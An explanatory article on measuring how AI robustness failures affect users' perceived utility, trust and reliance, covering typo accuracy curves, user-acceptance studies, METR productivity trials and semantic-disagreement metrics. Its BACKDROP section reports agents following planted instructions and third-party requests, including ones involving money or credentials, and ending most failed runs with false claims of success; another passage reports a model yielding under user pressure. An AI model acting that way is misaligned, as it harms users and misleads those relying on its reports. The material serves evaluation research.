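# Measuring perceived utility loss and trust erosion after AI robustness failures

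## Robustness failures and what accuracy curves leave out

Robustness is an artificial intelligence (AI) system's ability to keep performing well when its inputs or surroundings differ from what its developers expected. For example, users may misspell words or photograph documents in bad light, or an online service that an AI assistant depends on may stop responding halfway through a booking. A *robustness failure* is a failure that appears when inputs or conditions change in ways the system should have handled. People can disagree about what a system should handle. Few would blame a translation system for failing on a page of random letters, but most would say a system has failed if it misreads a question because of one mistyped letter, since a human reader would barely notice the typo.

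Machine-learning researchers mostly measure robustness by counting how many more answers go wrong under such changes. Other researchers study whether users notice the errors, what harm the errors cause and whether users keep using the system. The two kinds of measurement can give different results, because users may not notice the errors behind a large drop in accuracy but may abandon a system after a small one.

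Definitions of robustness vary. In their survey *A.I. Robustness*, Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues (2022) called the notion ill-defined and separated two main branches: robustness to adversarial perturbations, which an attacker designs to cause an error, and robustness to natural perturbations, such as the grain in a photograph taken in low light. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Islands*, use a broader definition for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by operating other software. They define a robust agent as one that maintains its intended behaviour under hostile inputs and under noisy, partial or malformed signals from its environment.

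### Making an accuracy curve

An *accuracy curve* plots the share of tasks a system does correctly against *perturbation strength*, which is how far a tester has moved the input or environment from the clean case. To make one, the tester applies one kind of disturbance at several strengths to the same set of tasks and marks each output right or wrong.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, did this for language models and typing errors. Their keyboard noise replaces one letter of a chosen word with its neighbour on the keyboard, and they set the strength by the share of words affected: 5, 10, 20 or 30 per cent. They drew 1,000 questions from each of four standard test sets and repeated the exercise with three random seeds, so that luck in the placing of the typos would largely average out. The results for one small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, look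 like this:

| Share of words affected | Maths problems, typos | Maths problems, filler words | Yes/no reading questions, typos |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.845 | 0.845 | 0.878 |
| 5% | 0.760 | 0.836 | 0.845 |
| 10% | 0.706 | 0.840 | 0.803 |
| 20% | 0.461 | 0.842 | 0.688 |
| 30% | 0.191 | 0.840 | 0.549 |

On the maths problems, accuracy falls slowly at first and then sharply. Adding filler words such as "um" lengthens the question without damaging any word in it, and accuracy barely changes, which is evidence against blaming the loss on longer prompts. On the yes/no questions, guessing at random would score about 0.5, so an accuracy of 0.549 is barely better than chance.

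An accuracy curve for one task or model is a poor guide to others. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) reports that Qwen models' accuracy hardly changed under 10 per cent noise on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, but fell from about 40 to about 27 per cent on multilingual maths at 70 per cent noise. High accuracy on clean text does not guarantee robustness either. In *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026), the model with the highest clean score lost nearly nine times as much accuracy to typos as a closely related model did, although the test used only one random placement of the typos. Zhu and colleagues also tested a stronger model, GPT-5.4, on 100 questions per test set, with typos in 10 per cent of words. Its average accuracy fell from 0.908 to 0.815. With extended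 reasoning on, it fell further, from 0.905 to 0.758.

### BACKDROP and the uncooperative world

Typos are a natural disturbance to test in a system that answers questions, but an agent that reads mail, moves money and changes settings also depends on the state of its environment. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (Lia and Roy Dipta, 2026) introduces BACKDROP, a test of this dependence. It has 618 tasks set in nine simulated apps filled with the records of invented people. Each task has a clean version, versions with one hazard each, and a version with every hazard that fits the task, up to four. The user's instruction and the correct final state are the same in every version, so a fall in the pass rate comes from the environment.

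The hazards are everyday ones. Someone other than the user may send a message asking to change the task. A record may contain planted instructions for an unrelated action, or other text may contain a request for a change in an app that the task does not require. The agent's action may also return an error that leaves it unclear whether the action went through.

Across 16 models, the average pass rate fell 38.2 points, from 69.5 per cent in the clean world to 31.3 per cent with the hazards combined. Every model's pass rate fell, and the five strongest models lost nearly twice as many points as the five weakest. With only the message from a third party, models lost 42.2 per cent of the passes they had achieved in the clean world, compared with 9.7 per cent for the planted text.

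These results show that clean scores overstate how well an agent will perform in messier conditions, and that choosing an agent by its clean-score ranking is risky. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth in the clean world but first under the combined hazards, with 72.5 per cent, while Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 92.4 to 27.5 per cent. Both models ran each task only once, whereas most of the others ran it four times.

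The same person cannot tell from the test how often the agent would fail *them*, because the test does not estimate how often such hazards turn up in their own mail and apps. If, purely for illustration, one task in ten carried the full set of hazards and the rest were clean, the average agent would pass about 65.7 per cent of the time, less than four points below its clean score. The measured losses also depend on how the hazards are constructed. Planted text removed 3.6 per cent of clean passes when it sat in an email and 24.3 per cent when it sat in a text message. The standard instructions told every agent to act alone and never ask for confirmation, so an agent that checks with its user before paying might do better. BACKDROP compares worlds with and without hazards rather than raising one hazard by degrees, so it is not an accuracy curve in the strict sense.

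The study had no human participants, and its "cost" is the share of clean passes that a hazard removes, not a value assigned by users. One measure does come close to a user's experience, because it counts failures that would have looked like finished work. With the hazards combined, 88 per cent of failed runs ended in a message claiming success, up from 81 per cent in the clean world.

### From failure to lost use

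Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a friend for dinner. The payment app returns an error, the agent tries again without checking, and both payments go through. In BACKDROP's single-hazard runs, 41.3 per cent of the mishandled errors led to an action taking effect twice. For this mistake to change how the user treats the agent, she has to notice it, judge how much she lost, and revise what she expects of the agent. She might then check every payment or go back to paying friends herself.

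Accuracy belongs to the first link. The second depends on *noticeability*, the likelihood that a user detects a failure, and here the agent's report of success makes the failure harder to notice. *Semantic disagreement*, which involves both links, is a difference in meaning between a system's answers to equivalent requests, between the user and the system, or between the user and the automatic scorer. If the agent gives two incompatible accounts of the same payment, the user can tell that something is wrong without knowing which account is right. If the user and the scorer disagree about what counts as a correct result, they will count different failures.

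Once she has noticed a failure, its severity matters. *Failure severity* is how bad the consequences are for her, regardless of perturbation strength. A duplicate ten-pound payment to a friend is a nuisance, but a duplicate rent payment may empty her account. Her judgement of these consequences affects *perceived utility*, which is how much she thinks the system is worth to her after accounting for its errors and the work of checking it.

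*Trust* belongs to the fourth link in the chain and is a user's willingness to be vulnerable to the system because she expects it to perform well. *Reliance*, at the end of the chain, is what she does, such as accepting an answer or delegating a task, regardless of how she says she feels. *Trust erosion* is a fall in trust or reliance caused by one or more failures. Researchers measure it against an earlier level or a control group.

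The chain helps keep the measures separate, but people will not always follow every step in order. An employee may stop trusting a tool but keep using it because their firm requires it. Someone else may abandon a tool because of a colleague's bad experience, without having seen it fail.

Each link therefore needs evidence from people, but papers on agents often assume the link. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that inconsistent approvals and denials erode user trust, and that poorly matched confidence leads users to trust too much or to defer needlessly. Both claims are plausible, but their experiments measured agents, not users. They cite an Anthropic study of over 80,000 people in which unreliability, including the burden of verification, was the most frequent concern about AI. The study is good evidence that people worry about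 errors and checking, but weaker evidence about how many of them stop using a system after a failure.

### What averaging discards

An accuracy score averages ones and zeros, which discards much of what a user would want to know.

Accuracy curves most obviously leave out which tasks failed. At 30 per cent typos, the four open models that Zhu and colleagues tested averaged below 0.40 across all tasks. That average would overstate accuracy for a user who brings only maths problems or only reading questions, and understate it for a user who brings only the other kind. Qi and colleagues make the same point about agents, where two systems with the same aggregate score may have profiles that no single number can rank. Individual answers can also change from right to wrong and from wrong to right while the total stays level.

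Accuracy curves also leave out how badly a system failed. Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice*, reviewed 200 research papers on language and vision and argued that common metrics treat all failures as equivalent. A vision model is penalised equally for missing a pedestrian on the pavement and missing one crossing the road. The worst errors may be no rarer than milder ones. In BACKDROP, agents carried out a third party's request in 45.9 per cent of runs when it asked for something reversible and in 44.8 per cent when it involved money or credentials. Rabanser and colleagues leave severity out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide the fact that an agent behaves safely 99 per cent of the time but does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1 per cent.

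An accuracy score also leaves out when the failures happened. A system that fails ten of a hundred tasks scores 90 per cent whether it fails the first ten or the failures are scattered throughout. The timing doesn't matter in a benchmark, where each task starts afresh, but a new user who sees ten failures in a row may give up before the eleventh task.

How confidently a system errs can change even when its accuracy barely does. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) removed accents and apostrophes from French questions and added typos, at two strengths. At the higher strength, the accuracy of one model, Qwen3-32B, fell from 80.65 to 79.97 per cent, which was not a statistically significant change, but its Brier score rose significantly, from 0.276 to 0.289. The Brier score measures the squared distance between the probabilities a model assigns and the correct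 answer, so higher is worse. The rise is small, and users would not ordinarily see these internal probabilities. *Confidence calibration*, the match between the confidence a system states and how often it is right, matters more directly to someone deciding whether to double-check an answer.

Finally, accuracy curves leave out *whether an agent fails the same tasks each time*. Rabanser and colleagues measured this consistency by running each agent five times on every task. A task scores (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds, and the agent's score is the average over tasks. Two hypothetical agents that both succeed 80 per cent of the time can score very differently. An agent that always succeeds at four-fifths of its tasks and always fails at the rest scores 1, while one that succeeds at every task in four runs out of five scores (0.6)², or 0.36. Users of the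 first agent can learn which tasks to do themselves, but users of the second have to check everything. A high score doesn't show that an agent is useful, since one that always fails also scores 1. The 15 models in the study showed only modest consistency.

Testers can recover some of what accuracy curves leave out by reporting more numbers. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) varies repeated runs, perturbation strength and the rate of tool faults together, which produces a surface instead of a curve. But these results still describe only the agent's behavior and don't measure how its failures affect perceived utility or trust.

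### Robustness research without users

Tocchetti and colleagues searched four databases for robustness research published from January 2012 to July 2022, analysed 560 papers and summarised 380 of them. They named the absence of human-centred work as a prominent gap, even though their search terms included "human-in-the-loop" and "human knowledge". The people involved in the studies were mostly practitioners building models or annotators labelling data. Researchers who altered text to fool a model had seldom run user studies on whether readers found the altered text realistic, let alone on how the resulting errors affected trust.

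The survey does not count studies with end users, and it excluded papers that required specialist knowledge of a domain such as healthcare. Its search could easily have missed psychological research on trust in machines. Its finding is best read as applying to the robustness literature, where the main absence it identified was that of engineers.

Researchers need experiments on people to learn how a failure affects users. Under *random assignment*, chance decides which participants see the system fail, so the groups should not differ systematically beforehand. A *control group* uses the system without the failure, so a later difference in trust between the groups suggests an effect of the failure rather than of fatigue or growing familiarity. A *between-subjects* design puts different people in each condition. A *within-subjects* design takes each person through all the conditions and compares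 people with themselves, which usually requires fewer participants. BACKDROP compares tasks with themselves across conditions in the same way. But unlike a simulated inbox, which a tester can reset after every run, a participant who has just watched an assistant pay a bill twice will remember it in the next condition.

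## Measuring perceived loss of utility

To measure what a failure costs users, researchers first have to define what the users had to lose. The usual definition comes from decision theory. The *expected utility* of giving a task to a system is the probability of each possible outcome times its value to the user, summed over all the outcomes, less the cost of checking the system's work:

*U* = Σ *p*ᵢ*v*ᵢ − *c*

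Here *p*ᵢ is the probability of outcome *i*, *v*ᵢ is its value, which is negative for a harmful outcome, and *c* is the time or money spent on checking. Every *v*ᵢ and *c* must be in the same unit, such as minutes or pounds.

### Two assistants with the same accuracy

Suppose two assistants each get 80 of 100 tasks right, and each correct task adds 1 to the user's utility. If each of the first assistant's 20 errors subtracts 1, the total is 80 − 20 = 60. If 10 of the second assistant's errors subtract 1 each and the other 10 subtract 10 each, the total is 80 − 10 − 100 = −30. The two assistants are equally accurate, but the user would be better off with no assistant than with the second one.

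These totals assume that the user checks nothing. Suppose instead that she checks every task, that each check subtracts 0.3 from the total, and that checking catches every error before it does harm. Each assistant is then worth 80 − 30 = 50. Checking makes her slightly worse off with the first assistant and much better off with the second, so she needs to know how much harm the errors would do before she can decide whether to check.

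Accuracy ranks systems by their utility only in a special case, which *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) describes for systems that give yes-or-no answers. Here *c* now stands for the loss from one kind of error, and 1 − *c* for the loss from the other. If *c* is one half, every error causes the same loss, the average loss *R* is half the error rate, and accuracy equals 1 − 2*R*. The system with the highest accuracy then has the lowest average loss, but it may not when the two kinds of error cause different losses.

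Perceived utility is the same sum, calculated from the user's own beliefs. She may overrate the system because she missed some of its errors, or underrate it because she vividly remembers one bad error. She may also count things the researcher left out, such as relief at not having to do a dull job, in which case her figure is not a mistake. Researchers usually ask for one overall judgement rather than separate probabilities and values. They measure perceived loss as the fall in that judgement after a failure, or as the difference in judgement between people who saw the failure and people who did not.

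### Ratings, prices, choices and workload

Researchers have several ways of getting such a judgement:

| Instrument | Typical question or task | Resulting number |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness and satisfaction ratings | Do you agree that the system was useful, or that you are satisfied with it? | Average on a five- or seven-point scale |
| Acceptability judgements | Would you accept a system that made these errors? | Share of people who accept each level of error |
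| Willingness to pay | What is the most you would give up to keep the system? | Sum of money or share of income |
| Choice against a fallback | Use the system, or do the task another way | Share of choices that go to the system |
| Workload scales | How much effort, time pressure and frustration did the task involve? | Score, often from 0 to 100 |

Ratings are easy to collect, but they also reflect how pleasant the system was to use. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave one language model different standing instructions. The version told to put accuracy before agreement still had the right answer 81.9 per cent of the time after a simulated user pressed it to change its answer, compared with 59.6 per cent for the version with no special instructions. When 200 people discussed policy questions with the different versions, however, the more accurate one averaged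 3.76 out of 5 for satisfaction, and the uninstructed one averaged 4.41. In a separate study of 198 people writing emails, the version they used made no detectable difference to the quality of the final drafts.

These results don't show that people prefer wrong answers, because the accuracy figures and the satisfaction ratings came from different tasks, and the policy questions had no agreed right answer. The instructions may have changed the assistant's tone as well as its readiness to agree. But a researcher with only the satisfaction ratings would have picked the version that gave in more easily under pressure.

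Ratings also depend on when researchers ask for them. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (Müller, 2025), participants rated a simulated AI that was supposed to highlight everyone near a railway track in sequences of ten images. When the AI missed people, ratings of single images averaged 76.1 out of 100, but ratings of whole sequences averaged only 65.3. Averaged over misses and false alarms, sequence ratings were 76.7 when two images contained a mistake, 70.9 when three did and 68.4 when all ten did. Only the drop from two to three was statistically significant. Sequence ratings therefore nearly levelled off after three bad images, although the AI's accuracy kept falling.

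A price has the advantage of a unit that people can compare across systems. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent claimed to be willing to sacrifice 29 per cent of their salary to keep AI tools for one month. METR considers this weak evidence. Nobody had to pay, some answers exceeded the respondent's whole estimated wage, and a language model had estimated the salaries from employer and location. An employee's price can also be a poor guide to what the tools are worth, since the employer receives most of the value of faster work. METR suggests making the question real by taking away some respondents' access for a month. (Bets on whether a system will be right also put money behind a judgement, but they are closer to a measure of trust.)

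A user choosing between a system and a fallback has a stake in the choice even without payment, because she has to live with the result. But how often users choose the system depends heavily on the fallback. They will choose even a poor translation tool nearly every time if the alternative is a dictionary. People may also choose out of habit or because they are wrong about which option is better, and may regret delegating the task.

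The options can also be two systems. *How Much Imprecision is Enough Imprecision in my Classifier?* (Lopes de Souza et al., 2026) proposes learning a user's preferences by showing her two classifiers' answers on selected cases. Classifiers assign labels, and the ones in this paper may give several when unsure. For a picture of a car, one classifier might answer with three kinds of vehicle, including a car, and the other with a car and an animal. The second answer is shorter, but the user may still prefer the first because its labels are closer in meaning. She may even prefer a vague wrong answer to a precise wrong one, because the vagueness can be a sign not to rely on it. A score that marks each answer right or wrong would not capture either preference.

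Workload scales measure the effort side of the formula. On the best known, the NASA Task Load Index, people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. A low score can easily be mistaken for a sign that the agent worked well. If an agent pays a bill twice and reports success, a user who believes the report will rate her workload as low because she has done almost nothing. Her score would rise if she started checking the agent's payments, even though checking might save her money.

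### Acceptability of accuracy

*How Good is 85%?* (Kay, Patel and Kientz, 2015) is one origin of the method of linking error rates to what users will accept. The practical problem was that researchers had built a sensor system that was 85 to 90 per cent accurate at identifying which household appliance was running, and had spent years raising that to 94 per cent without knowing whether users would have been content with less.

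Kay and colleagues described errors by precision and recall. *Precision* is the share of a system's detections that are correct, and *recall* is the share of real events that it detects. With *TP* for true positives (correct detections), *FP* for false positives (false alarms) and *FN* for false negatives (misses):

precision = *TP* / (*TP* + *FP*)

recall = *TP* / (*TP* + *FN*)

In one survey scenario, participants imagined using a clothes dryer ten times. The monitor correctly reported eight uses, missed two, and twice reported the dryer when a different appliance was running. Precision and recall were therefore both 8/10, or 0.8. The survey used counts because earlier research suggested that people reason better with them than with percentages. Each application had 16 scenarios, which combined four levels of precision with four of recall. For each, participants rated on seven-point scales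 whether they would find the accuracy acceptable, find the system useful and start using it within six months.

Fifty people took part in the first study. Kay and colleagues then looked for the average of precision (*P*) and recall (*R*) that best predicted whether someone would call the accuracy acceptable. The best candidate was a weighted geometric mean:

*M* = *P*^α × *R*^(1−α)

The weight α runs from 0, where only recall matters, to 1, where only precision does. Ratings from the group that judged two versions of a burglar alarm gave a weight of 0.42 when the alarm sent the owner a text message and 0.53 when it called the police. With the text-message weight, a detector with precision 0.9 and recall 0.5 scores 0.64, and one with precision 0.5 and recall 0.9 scores 0.70, so people should prefer the second, which catches more burglars. With the police weight, the same detectors score 0.68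 and 0.66, so people should prefer the first, because a false alarm is worse when it brings the police.

The difference between the two weights was statistically credible, but the reversal is less certain, because the plausible range for the police alarm included equal weighting. The samples were also small. A different group of participants gave the text-message alarm a weight of 0.30.

Kay and colleagues tested whether people's answers about imaginary systems predict how they feel about real ones. They asked 22 people in Seattle to rate the rain forecasts of weather services they already used, and then to rate imaginary versions with stated error rates. The model's predictions of the real ratings were off by an average of 0.93 points on the seven-point scale, only slightly better than the 1.09 points from guessing the middle rating for everyone.

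People rated real forecasts as more acceptable than imaginary ones of the same accuracy, and their ratings of real forecasts depended less on accuracy. The correlation between acceptability and usefulness was 0.98 for imaginary forecasts but only 0.37 for real ones. A survey that describes a system only by its errors makes people think about errors, while someone checking a real forecast also cares about how easy the app is to use. The comparison also has a selection problem, since people had presumably stopped using the forecasts they found unacceptable.

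Acceptability also changes with the setting. *Accuracy Standards for AI at Work vs. Personal Life* (2026) reports that people demand significantly stricter accuracy at work than in their personal lives. It also points out that accuracy is often a matter of degree, and that users may tolerate small imperfections depending on the stakes, how hard the output is to check and whether they can undo a mistake. Two respondents who ask for "high accuracy" may therefore want different things, and the counts that Kay and colleagues used reduce that ambiguity.

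### False alarms and missed meetings

Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019), in *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?*, moved from imagined errors to experienced ones. They built an email inbox with a scheduling assistant that highlighted sentences asking for a meeting. Clicking a highlight opened a shortcut for adding the meeting to the calendar. Participants had to deal with 20 emails, and the assistant classified exactly half of them correctly in each of two versions:

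| | Correct detections | Correct silences | False alarms | Misses | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly false alarms | 5 | 5 | 8 | 2 | 38.5% | 71.4% |
| Mostly misses | 5 | 5 | 2 | 8 | 71.4% | 38.5% |

In the study by Kocielnik and colleagues, the 325 participants who passed the attention checks preferred the version with more false alarms. The researchers had expected the opposite, in line with what they described as a common belief among practitioners. Participants judged the preferred version more accurate by about 13 percentage points and gave it a higher acceptance score, 5.65 against 5.12 on a seven-point scale. Acceptance was the average of five ratings: helpfulness, productivity, annoyance (reversed), future use and willingness to recommend the assistant.

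Participants rated acceptance both before and after the task, so the study measures perceived loss directly. Average acceptance fell by 0.16 points in the version with mostly false alarms and by 0.56 in the version with mostly misses. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because misses take more effort to recover from. A user can ignore a wrong highlight, but after a miss she has to find the request and enter the meeting by hand.

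This explanation is plausible, but the design cannot isolate it. Judging from the counts, the inbox contained 7 real meeting requests in one version and 13 in the other, so participants who saw mostly misses also had nearly twice as many meetings to handle. Some of their dissatisfaction may have come from the extra work rather than the assistant's errors. A cleaner comparison would put ten real requests in both inboxes. One assistant could detect eight of them and raise eight false alarms, while the other detected two and raised two. Both would be right half the time, but the first would produce more helpful highlights.

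The study also shows that ratings can change while the system's accuracy stays the same. Before the task, some participants saw a gauge stating the assistant's accuracy, examples of how it made decisions, or a slider for adjusting its sensitivity. Among people who used the version whose errors were mostly misses, average acceptance was 5.23 with one of these preparations and 4.56 without. The preparations had no detectable effect on how well or how quickly people did the task. Researchers comparing perceived losses therefore need to give every group the same introduction.

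Neither study appears to have been directly replicated since 2025. Müller's railway experiments are the closest later test of whether people judge misses more harshly than false alarms. In the second experiment, 33 people rated both kinds of error on the same images, giving misses an average of 65.3 and false alarms 78.8. This agrees with the scheduling result but has a different explanation. Many of the missed people were standing in the train's path, while few of the false alarms were there. Among errors outside the path, misses scored about nine points lower than false alarms when close to the train, and less than two points lower when further away.

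The severity of the error accounts for much of the apparent dislike of misses. Participants gave an average rating of 38.3 when the AI missed someone on the track right in front of the train, and 80.1 when it missed someone far away and off the track. They did this even though Müller had told them that the AI could not assess danger and that its only job was to find people. Such ratings are a biased measure of how well the AI did its assigned task, but they may be a better guide to the harm its errors could do than a count of misses. The participants judged the system as outside observers, so the experiment cannot show how they would have rated one they had to work with.

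### Feeling faster and being faster

People's sense of how long a task took can be checked against the actual time, unlike their satisfaction or acceptance, which have no correct value. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) compares perceived and actual time in METR's randomised trial of 16 software developers. They completed 246 tasks on projects where they had an average of five years' experience. The trial randomly assigned each task to allow or prohibit AI tools.

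Before the study, the developers forecast that AI would cut their completion time by 24 per cent. Afterwards, they still estimated that it had cut it by 20 per cent. Tasks actually took 19 per cent longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent. For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the developers' later estimate implies 80 minutes with it, while the measured effect implies 119.

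This is strong evidence that people can misjudge the time a tool saves them, even when they are experts doing familiar work, but it is weaker evidence about utility as a whole. A developer might reasonably accept slower work if it was less tiring, a benefit the trial's headline measure did not count. The developers also chose which tasks to submit, and one wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that he had held back tasks too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. The slowdown may therefore not extend to the work where he valued AI most. His selection doesn't easily explain why developers misjudged the time AI saved on the tasks they did submit, unless they were thinking of their other work when they gave their estimates.

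METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. In results published in February, METR (2026) estimated that tasks took the returning developers 18 per cent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. For the new developers, the estimate was 4 per cent less, with an interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more. Both intervals include no effect.

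METR regards these figures as unreliable because developers were increasingly unwilling to work without AI, which weakened the comparison. More developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and 30 to 50 per cent of those surveyed were withholding some tasks for the same reason. One participant finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from 150 to 50 dollars an hour, which probably made refusing easier. Some developers worked on something else while an agent ran, which made it hard to tell how long a task had taken.

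The missing tasks were probably those where AI would have helped most, so METR thinks the true speedup is likely to be larger than its estimates. The size of the difference depends on assumptions about work that nobody timed. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a re-analysis posted on a forum, estimates a speedup of about 20 per cent, using values its author chose to favour high speedups.

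Since the follow-up, METR believes that developers were probably faster with AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, so the 19 per cent slowdown should no longer be quoted as current. The follow-up did not overturn the finding about perception, because it reported no new comparison between how fast developers felt and how fast they were. Developers may since have become better judges of their own speed, or the tools may have improved enough to make an optimistic guess more accurate.

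It also produced an unplanned measure based on choice. Developers gave up paid work to avoid working without AI, which shows a strong preference for it. But the developers in the first trial had also believed in the tools, and they were slower with them. A refusal to work without AI could come from a real gain in speed, relief at avoiding tedious work or the same misjudgement, and we can't tell these apart from the choice alone.

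Asking people about speed can also exaggerate the benefit even when their sense of time is accurate. In METR's survey of technical workers, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but estimated that the *value* of their work rose by a factor of 1.4 to 2, depending on the wording of the question. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken far longer by hand, but that the project didn't much need. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group in the survey. They may have learned caution from the 2025 trial or overcorrected because of it, and their work may suit AI less well.

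METR is considering shorter, more intensive trials with higher pay, and trials in which everyone does the same fixed tasks. Either could make it harder for developers to avoid working without AI. To find out whether developers' perceptions now match their performance, the researchers would also have to ask them to estimate how long each task took before showing them the measured time.

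## Measuring semantic disagreement

Suppose a user asks her bank's assistant when her card payment is due, and it answers "3 October". The next day she words the question differently and the assistant answers "5 October". She can tell at least one answer is wrong, and researchers can measure this kind of disagreement without an answer key.

Semantic disagreement can take three forms, and measuring each requires different data. Researchers can measure whether a system's answers disagree with each other by sending it equivalent requests and comparing the answers. To measure whether a user and the system disagree about what the user asked, they need the user's own account of what she meant. For example, she may have wanted to know when her payment was due, but the assistant gave the date of her statement. To measure whether a user and an automatic scorer disagree about which outputs are acceptable,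 researchers need both verdicts on the same outputs. A scorer that requires an exact text match might reject "the third of October" because its key says "3 October", although the user would accept either.

### Paraphrases and groups of answers

To compare a system's answers with each other, researchers first need paraphrased questions. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used a language model to reword questions from four standard test sets. They discarded rewordings that shared 80 per cent or more of their words with the original, then those that failed either of two automatic checks of meaning. People also judged about 1,250 pairs of original and reworded questions.

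A model may do better on questions worded in its own style. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) therefore always used a paraphrasing model from a different family than the model under test. Faghih and colleagues did not take this precaution with GPT-4.1-mini, which wrote the paraphrases, helped check them and was also one of the models tested.

Language models usually generate their words partly at random, so the same wording can produce different answers. Faghih and colleagues switched this randomness off, so any difference between answers came from the wording. A tester who wants to know what users of an ordinary chatbot will see should leave the randomness on, ask each wording several times, and compare the disagreement between wordings with the disagreement within one wording.

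The tester then groups the answers by meaning. One statement *entails* another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, put two answers in the same group only if each entails the other, using language models to judge entailment. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) sets out the steps. The program compares each answer in turn with the groups formed so far. The answer joins a group if it and an answer already in that group entail each other, and otherwise it starts a new group. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a recent benchmark for detecting false answers, still uses this two-way rule.

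The disagreement score is the share of pairs of answers that fall in different groups. With *n* answers, of which *n*ₖ are in group *k*:

*D* = 1 − Σ *n*ₖ(*n*ₖ − 1) / (*n*(*n* − 1))

Suppose five wordings of "When does the museum close on Sundays?" produce the answers "5 pm", "17:00", "at five in the afternoon", "6 pm" and "it doesn't open on Sundays". The first three form one group, and the other two each form their own. Of the ten possible pairs of answers, three are within the large group and the other seven differ in meaning, so *D* is 0.7. It would be 0 if all the answers meant the same and 1 if no two did.

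Farquhar and colleagues summarise the groups with *semantic entropy*, −Σ *p*ₖ log *p*ₖ, where *p*ₖ is the share of answers in group *k*. For the museum example, it is about 0.95 using natural logarithms. They sampled ten answers to a single wording of each question and tested whether high entropy predicted errors. Across 30 combinations of model and task, a randomly chosen wrong answer had a higher score than a random right one about 79 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for an entropy that ignored meaning. The models, such as LLaMA 2, are now several generations old.

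Neither score detects an error that a system makes every time. If the assistant answers "6 pm" to all five wordings but the museum closes at 5 pm, *D* is still 0.

The two-way rule can also be stricter than a user would be. When Farquhar and colleagues asked when the broadcaster BSkyB had launched its digital service, some answers gave the full date and others only the year. The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the program counted two meanings, although the difference probably wouldn't have mattered to the person asking. In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) compared 60 pairs of ChatGPT answers and found many that fell between contradiction and rewording. In some pairs, both answers made the same main point, but one gave more supporting detail.

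Long answers make this worse because they can partly agree. For biographies, Farquhar and colleagues split each text into factual claims, generated questions that each claim would answer, and measured how much new answers to those questions disagreed. If only the main point matters to the user, it is simpler to extract that point from each answer before grouping the answers.

### Level accuracy, changing answers

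Consider a system that answers ten questions in two wordings and gets 7 right each time, with only 4 questions right under both:

| | Right under wording B | Wrong under wording B |
|---|---|---|
| Right under wording A | 4 | 3 |
| Wrong under wording A | 3 | 0 |

Accuracy is 70 per cent under both wordings, but the answers to 6 of the 10 questions change between right and wrong. Each question has one pair of answers, so the average *D* is 0.6 if every question has a single right answer. With two scores of 7 out of 10, anywhere from zero to six answers could have changed in this way, and an accuracy curve would be flat in every case.

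Faghih and colleagues found milder versions of this in 13 models. On a set of difficult factual questions, GPT-4.1 answered 38.3 per cent correctly in the original wording. Scoring each question by its most common result across all the wordings gave 38.4 per cent. Yet the original result differed from the most common one for 13.9 per cent of the questions, and results varied across the wordings for 29.7 per cent. On another factual test, a small Qwen model's accuracy was 16.9 per cent by either method, but 23.1 per cent of the results differed.

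Some of these changes would do a user no harm. The factual tests graded each answer as right, wrong or not attempted, so a change could mean that the model declined a question it had previously got wrong. The rates may also overstate how often current systems change their results, since GPT-4.1 was among the strongest models in the study, and larger models and those using extended reasoning were generally more consistent. On school maths problems, only 3.1 per cent of GPT-4.1's results differed from the most common one.

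Faghih and colleagues also report the share of questions that a model gets right under every wording, and the share that it gets right under at least one. In the ten-question example, these are 4 out of 10 and 10 out of 10. The first share is useful to someone who needs the right answer however she phrases her question. Each extra wording can only lower the first share or raise the second, so both are comparable only between tests with the same number of wordings.

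Measures that record only whether each answer is right miss disagreement between wrong answers. *RoParQ* (2025) defines consistency using the standard deviation of a model's accuracy across three paraphrases of each question, averaged over questions. A model that gives three different wrong answers to a question has zero accuracy on every paraphrase, so it counts as perfectly consistent on that question. The bank's customer would notice three different dates. Grouping answers by entailment would count the dates as different answers, and for maths problems Faghih and colleagues ran a second analysis that treated each wrong number as a separate answer.

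### Checking that the meaning survived

A different answer to a reworded question is evidence of a failure only if both questions mean the same thing. For *Hallucination-R1* (2026), at least three graduate students judged each of 500 pairs of original and reworded questions, and a majority vote decided whether the meaning was the same. They were to accept a reworded question only if it left the key entities, relations, conditions and intent unchanged. The students saw only the questions, so the model's answers could not influence them.

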